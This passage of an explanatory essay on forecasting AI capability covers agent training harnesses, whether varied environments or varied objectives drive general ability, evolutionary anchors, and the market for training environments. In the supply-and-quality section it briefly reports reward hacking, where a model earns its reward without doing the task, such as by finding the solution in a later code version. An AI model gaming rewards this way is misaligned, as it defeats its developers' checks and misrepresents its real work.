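The environment can also change while the app, the files and the goal stay the same. An agent works through a harness, the software that gives it instructions, offers it tools and reports the results of its actions. One harness might give a tool a descriptive name, while another might label it with a meaningless code and add fake tools that do nothing. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the harness.

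The harness had five parts: the instructions, the tools, the feedback, the handling of past information and the order of work. With three versions of each part, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. Training used 18 of them, chosen so that for any two parts, every version of one appeared equally often with every version of the other. All the agents trained on the same collection of office-style tasks, such as working with files.

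The table shows results for a 30-billion-parameter model on new tasks of this kind. The unfamiliar harnesses are 18 combinations kept out of training. Claude Code is a commercial harness that none of the agents trained with.

| Harness used in the test | No further training | Trained with one harness | Trained with 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single training harness | Not reported | 59.8% | 59.6% |
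| Unfamiliar combinations | 34.8% | 48.1% | 58.6% |
| Claude Code | 37.6% | 46.0% | 49.6% |

The agent trained with one harness lost more than 11 points when the harness changed. The agent trained with 18 harnesses lost only 1 point on unfamiliar combinations, though it still did much worse in Claude Code. This is clear evidence that varying the environment produces robustness when the goals stay the same. But the extra harnesses did not make the agent better at the work itself, since the two agents did equally well in the harness they shared.

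More variety again did not always help. A smaller model did worse after training with all 243 harnesses than with the balanced set of 18, even though the 243 included the ones in the test. Both runs had the same budget of about 4,800 pairings of a task with a harness, which allowed about 270 for each of the 18 harnesses but only about 20 for each of the 243. When Bai and colleagues instead trained the smaller model with 18 harnesses chosen at random, it reached 47.9% on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 52.8% for the balanced set.

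### New worlds bring new goals

In these studies, the most valuable kind of variety is also the hardest to classify as either environmental variability or breadth of objectives, because new surroundings bring new goals, as they do in generated worlds. An agent can return a purchase in a shopping app but not in a fitness app, so when Apple's researchers added apps, they also added goals, even if the total number of requests stayed the same.

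The coding experiments have the same problem. They kept the number of tasks constant as the number of repositories grew, but the tasks themselves probably changed. In the study's main collection, a typical coding task fitted 18 of the 128 environments, and each repository accounted for about 12, so most tasks would have fitted only one or two repositories. An agent trained in eight repositories had to fix faults in eight different kinds of program, so it had broader objectives than an agent trained in one.

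The case for environments is more modest in studies that changed the surroundings and clearly kept the goals the same. New tool structures had about the same exponent as new tasks, except in mathematics. New databases were better than new requests at large budgets. New harnesses made agents much more robust but did not improve their work in a familiar harness. New worlds may therefore do so well because they vary both the surroundings and the goals.

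An experiment could separate the effects of more environments and more tasks by giving some agents the same short list of requests in every app, such as finding an item and deleting the oldest record, and giving other agents a long list of requests in a few apps. Banyan's very simple world allowed layouts and recipes to vary independently, but few requests would make sense in every real app, and those would be rather dull.

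All these models had also been pretrained. The largest of Apple's models in the table could already fulfil 61.5% of AppWorld's harder requests. The experiments therefore measure what helps a model that has already learned about shops, calendars and computer programs. The best mixture for an untrained network could be quite different.

Most of the tests also resemble the training. Agents trained on repositories had to repair other repositories, and agents trained in apps had to use other apps. Each of Apple's training tasks involved only one app, while requests in AppWorld often involve several, so those agents did transfer what they learned to a more complicated setting, although the work was closely related.

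The exceptions are Forge, with its modest gains on general benchmarks, and the study of visual games. Zhu and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter model on three general benchmarks of questions about images. After training on the 30 chosen environments, its score rose from 66.0 to 67.9 on one and from 52.3 to 53.0 on another, and fell from 62.7 to 62.3 on the third. Training on all 170 environments made just as little difference, so even many varied games did not noticeably improve the model's broader understanding of images.

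## What this means for forecasting AI capability

A forecast of AI capability depends on whether progress is limited more by the supply of varied environments or by the breadth of objectives. Suppose a developer wants an agent that can do an accountant's job. If environments are the limit, progress depends on how many realistic ledgers, accounting programs and company archives the developer can build or buy, what they cost and how good they are. If objectives are the limit, a few accounting programs may be enough, and progress depends on how quickly people can specify the hundreds of different things accountants do and find ways to check the results. A program can easily check whether two totals match, but not whether a summary of a company's risks is fair.

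Computing power matters in both cases, but it can't fully make up for a missing input. The Python agents, for example, did worse when most of their training budget went to repeated attempts.

### Ngo's hard paths hypothesis

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that forecasters paid too much attention to computing power and algorithms and too little to environments. He contrasted two hypotheses. Under the easy paths hypothesis, ordinary training in any of many different environments would lead a large enough network to general intelligence. Under the hard paths hypothesis, few environments would do this, and most would produce a set of narrow skills, even if they contained many tasks.

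An environment can fail to produce general capability in two ways. A general agent may do no better in it than a narrow one, as in chess. Or a general agent would do best, but training would settle on a narrow solution because it follows small improvements, and the first steps towards generality bring none.

Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and the video game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but each time they got a program that was good at one game. He also imagined giving an animal species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy, and then letting only its brain evolve for 100 million years. He expected most species to get better at what they already did but never to reach advanced mathematics. Human ancestors lived in large groups, had nimble fingers and long childhoods, and benefited from teaching,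 and general intelligence may have required several of these at once.

Critics replied that a lack of environments was not holding researchers back. They argued that nobody had failed to master Go for lack of a simulator, and that agents did badly at Procgen even though it could generate as many levels as they needed. Ngo answered that the important question was whether better environments would allow much faster progress. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

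A stronger reply was that human language already supplies the rich environment. Early humans had little reason to share ideas before others could understand them, or to listen before others shared any. AI systems don't face this problem, because people have already written down a vast number of ideas. GPT-3 had learned many human concepts just by predicting text. Ngo accepted that this was evidence against his view, but thought models trained only on text might stop improving before they could reason well.

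Both sides were partly right. Training on text worked far better than training on any game, so broad competence was easier to reach than Ngo had feared. But developers then went back to building environments. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in early 2026, trace this return to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. They interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments and concluded that creating environments and tasks had become a key bottleneck.

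Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major recent gains to more computing power for reinforcement learning. This is compatible with Barber and Denain's argument that much of this computing power would be wasted without varied, high-quality tasks.

### What human evolution can tell a forecaster

Evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence from nothing, so forecasters often use it as a guide. They argue that if a blind process could do it, engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that evolution's success on Earth may be no evidence of how difficult the task was, because everyone who can ask the question lives where evolution succeeded. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would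 still find that evolution had produced them.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether it evolves easily or not, so our existence doesn't favour either possibility. The self-indication assumption adds that we should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, which would outweigh almost any evidence that it is hard. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

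Those who reject the self-indication assumption can look for abilities that evolved more than once, because our existence doesn't guarantee that they would evolve again. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows separately evolved good memories and the use of tools. Without any training, one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food. Some flexibility therefore seems to evolve fairly readily, in habitats as different as the seabed and the forest.

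This evidence doesn't cover every step to human-level intelligence. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. Only one lineage reached human-level intelligence, although Shulman and Bostrom note that humans may have prevented others from doing so by occupying the same niche. On Ngo's question, the animal evidence suggests that many environments lead to some general ability, but it doesn't show how many would lead to mathematics.

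### The evolution anchor and the cost of a world

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report used evolution to help estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a very different future. Epoch AI explains that she considered six comparisons with biology. One of them, the evolution anchor, is the total computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. According to *What role should evolutionary analogies play*, a survey of such arguments, Cotra estimated this at about 10^41 arithmetic operations and gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast. Many forecasters treat it as an upper limit, since engineers should be able to find a more efficient method than natural selection.

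The figure covers brains but not the world they lived in. Cotra approximated the computation needed for training as

*F* · *H* · *K* · *P*^α

Here *F* is the computation the model uses per second of its experience, *H* is the length of experience needed for each piece of feedback, and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α describe how much more practice larger models need. If simulating the environment takes *E* more computation per second, *F* becomes *F* + *E*. An environment that needs a tenth as much computation as the model adds 10% to the total, while one that needs 1,000 times as much multiplies the total by about 1,000. In 2012 Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers took about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would delay the forecast date by about 20 years.

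Cotra left *E* out because text and images took almost no computation to supply, and video games used roughly as much computation as the agents that played them. Nuño Sempere objects in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* that the world brains evolved in may have been at least as complex as the brains themselves.

A reply to Sempere estimates how much computation a simulated Earth would need. If simulating all the brains takes 10^25 operations per second, simulating their environment could take another 4 × 10^24 without changing the total much. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each 10-metre square would get nearly 10^12 operations per second, about as many as a good graphics card provides. That might be enough for a detailed landscape. But there are about 10^21 nematode worms and similar small animals, and giving each one a tenth of a graphics card would take about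 ten million times the computation in the original estimate.

The computation needed to simulate the environment therefore depends almost entirely on how detailed it must be for intelligence to evolve, which nobody knows. *Revisiting the evolution anchor* describes a project that tried to estimate this computation, made little progress and collected criticisms of the anchor instead. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best training world would closely resemble nature. They expect that a world designed to reward abstract reasoning would be more efficient, and they point out that very dangerous habitats discourage learning, because animals that die young have little time to benefit from it.

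The evolution anchor is least useful if environmental variability is what produces general capability. It adds up neural activity over evolutionary history, counting a neuron's activity the same whether the animal lived in a stable forest or a changing one. Even a perfect count would not show which kinds of change mattered, and researchers have not settled that from the fossil record.

### Byrnes's case against the analogy

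Steven Byrnes rejects the comparison altogether in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He defines the analogy by three features: people write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself. He expects AGI development to lack at least one of these. He prefers a comparison in which engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, and training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning.

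One of his arguments comes from the history of engineering. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics rather than breeding flying machines over thousands of generations. He also argues that automated search works well for programs that take little compute to run but are extremely complicated, such as one that recognises trucks. But a learning algorithm takes a lot of compute to run and relies on a few simple principles, so people should be able to design it themselves.

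If Byrnes is right, developers need experience rich enough for a learner that is already good, not an environment that could turn a worm's brain into a human one. Books and films may provide that experience. Cotra's lifetime anchor, based on the computation in one human upbringing, is only about 10^24 operations. The largest training runs had reached that level by December 2021 without producing transformative AI, so the learning algorithms of the time were not good enough to produce it with that much computation.

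Later results support each view only in part. Engineers designed the transformer and the methods used to train it, as Byrnes predicted. But training also produced ways of learning that nobody had programmed, such as in-context learning and the way DeepMind's AdA experiments. Byrnes had noticed something similar in GPT-3 but doubted that it was the right kind of learning for general intelligence. His argument affects how much the environment matters, because a learner has to get from training whatever engineers don't build into it.

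### Supply, price and quality

Most environments that developers now buy are copies of workplaces. Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, reports that Plato pays professionals to build simulations of their own jobs in customer support, finance or healthcare administration. Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*, reports that micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in 12 months on businesses' internal records, which it will use to build environments for more industries.

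Spending on environments is still small compared with spending on computing power. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was likely to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. Anthropic's actual spending on environments may be much lower. An estimate in Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts it at tens of millions of dollars a year, with three- to fivefold growth expected going into 2026.

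The prices Barber and Denain collected show how the two views lead to different forecasts. A good replica of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, can cost about $300,000, and a task typically costs $200 to $2,000. The computing power to train on each task costs about $2,400, according to Mechanize, which builds environments. At $1,000 per task, 300 tasks in one replica would cost about $1.3 million, including the replica and computing power. Spreading the same tasks over ten different replicas would cost about $4 million. If only the number and variety of tasks matter, the extra $2.7 million is wasted. With simple website copies at $20,000 each, using ten instead of one would add only $180,000.

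Language models can generate environments and tasks for a tiny fraction of these prices, as Apple's researchers did when they had a model write 64 apps, but quality is a problem. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies have too many bugs to be useful. Their interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by finding the solution in a later version of the code. Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and one suggested discarding a task once the success rate reached about 70%.

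Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. Shao (2026) reports in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* that the head of Halluminate, which sells financial training environments, thinks the environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful. At that rate, they would have to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. He has an interest in making that claim, but his company says that four of the five leading American developers of closed models are paying customers.

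These sales don't show whether environments or objectives matter more, because companies usually sell the two together. The complaints about quality slightly favour the objective claim, since reward hacking is a failure to specify or check a goal. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should share skills and not differ too much, which is a reason to doubt that more kinds of goal are always better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a third view, that a few carefully designed environments with reliable feedback may be more useful than many generated ones. They agree that experts are often the fastest source of good environments, but think generators are necessary for changing the rules cheaply and systematically.

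Developers increasingly build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret, so a forecast based on the sales of specialist companies could miss much of the supply of environments.

### How far the gains carry over

The strongest models are very broad, and companies are giving agents work that lasts for hours or days, but performance on professional work is still uneven. In August 2026 Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks from simulated company acquisitions, and the best averaged 51%. In one task, an agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal changed during the task, so the agent had to work out which instructions were still current. Models often relied on outdated information, left out required changes or chose the wrong method of analysis.

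Halluminate sells training to fix these weaknesses, and newer models may do better. The company also didn't know everything the models had trained on, so the result doesn't cleanly test transfer. Still, an average of 51% on such specialised work is far beyond what a narrow system could manage. The models' mistakes show that broad knowledge doesn't guarantee an agent will adapt when circumstances change during a job.

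There is some evidence that practice in one field doesn't carry over well to others. The founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than other kinds. Halluminate's head expects training environments to become more specialised by industry. Developers' purchases of financial environments are only weak evidence of poor transfer. Developers would have less reason to buy them if practice in software made agents equally good at finance, but they might still do so to gain a few points of reliability in a valuable market.

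Better evidence would come from experiments that start every agent from the same model and give each the same amount of practice. The table lists results that would help decide between the two views.

| Experiment or development | Result favouring environments | Result favouring objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Train agents on the same few goals in many more worlds | They improve at kinds of work they never practised | They become robust, but only at the goals they practised |
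| Add many new goals in a few fixed worlds | Progress soon stops, especially when the rules change | Agents keep improving, even in unfamiliar worlds |
| Move agents from software to finance | Agents from varied software worlds need little financial practice | Agents need practice at many financial goals, however varied their earlier worlds |
| Generated worlds become cheap and reliable | General capability rises quickly | Progress still waits for people to define and check new tasks |

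Bai and colleagues' experiment with harnesses is an example of the first-row result that favours objectives, though it changed only the software around the agent. Neither view would gain much support if a larger pretrained model did equally well with no extra practice. Apple's results hint at this possibility, since the choice of mixture hardly affected the largest model in the comparison.

### Two mistakes in extrapolation

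A forecaster might take a scaling exponent from one kind of work and apply it to another. Suppose agents fail at 20% of software repairs after training in ten code repositories, and their failure rate falls with an exponent of 0.4. With 1,000 repositories, the rate would be

20% × 100^(−0.4) ≈ 3%

Suppose the same agents fail at 60% of the tasks in a company acquisition. The forecaster, using the same exponent, would expect 1,000 repositories to reduce this to about 10%. But perhaps only 10 of the 60 points come from difficulty with unfamiliar files, which agents can learn to handle from repositories, and the other 50 come from not knowing which instruction in a chain of emails is still valid. The extra repositories would then reduce the 10 points to about 1.6 and leave the 50 unchanged, for a failure rate of nearly 52%.

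The exponent is correct for repairs in both scenarios. It describes how quickly one kind of error disappears, but a forecaster cannot tell from the repair data what share of the failures on other work are of that kind. Zhu and colleagues found an even less predictable pattern in visual games, where adding environments first helped and then hurt.

A system with a narrow training objective can still develop broad abilities. Two networks could both be trained to predict the next symbol in a file, one on records of chess games and the other on web pages. They would have the same loss formula, but the first could reduce its loss only by learning about chess and the people who play it, while the second could also do so by learning French, arithmetic and how to write programs. A forecaster who looked only at the formula would have no reason to expect different abilities.

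A system's earlier training matters for the same reason. Practicing poker made the SPIRAL model better at mathematics, but the model had already learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining.
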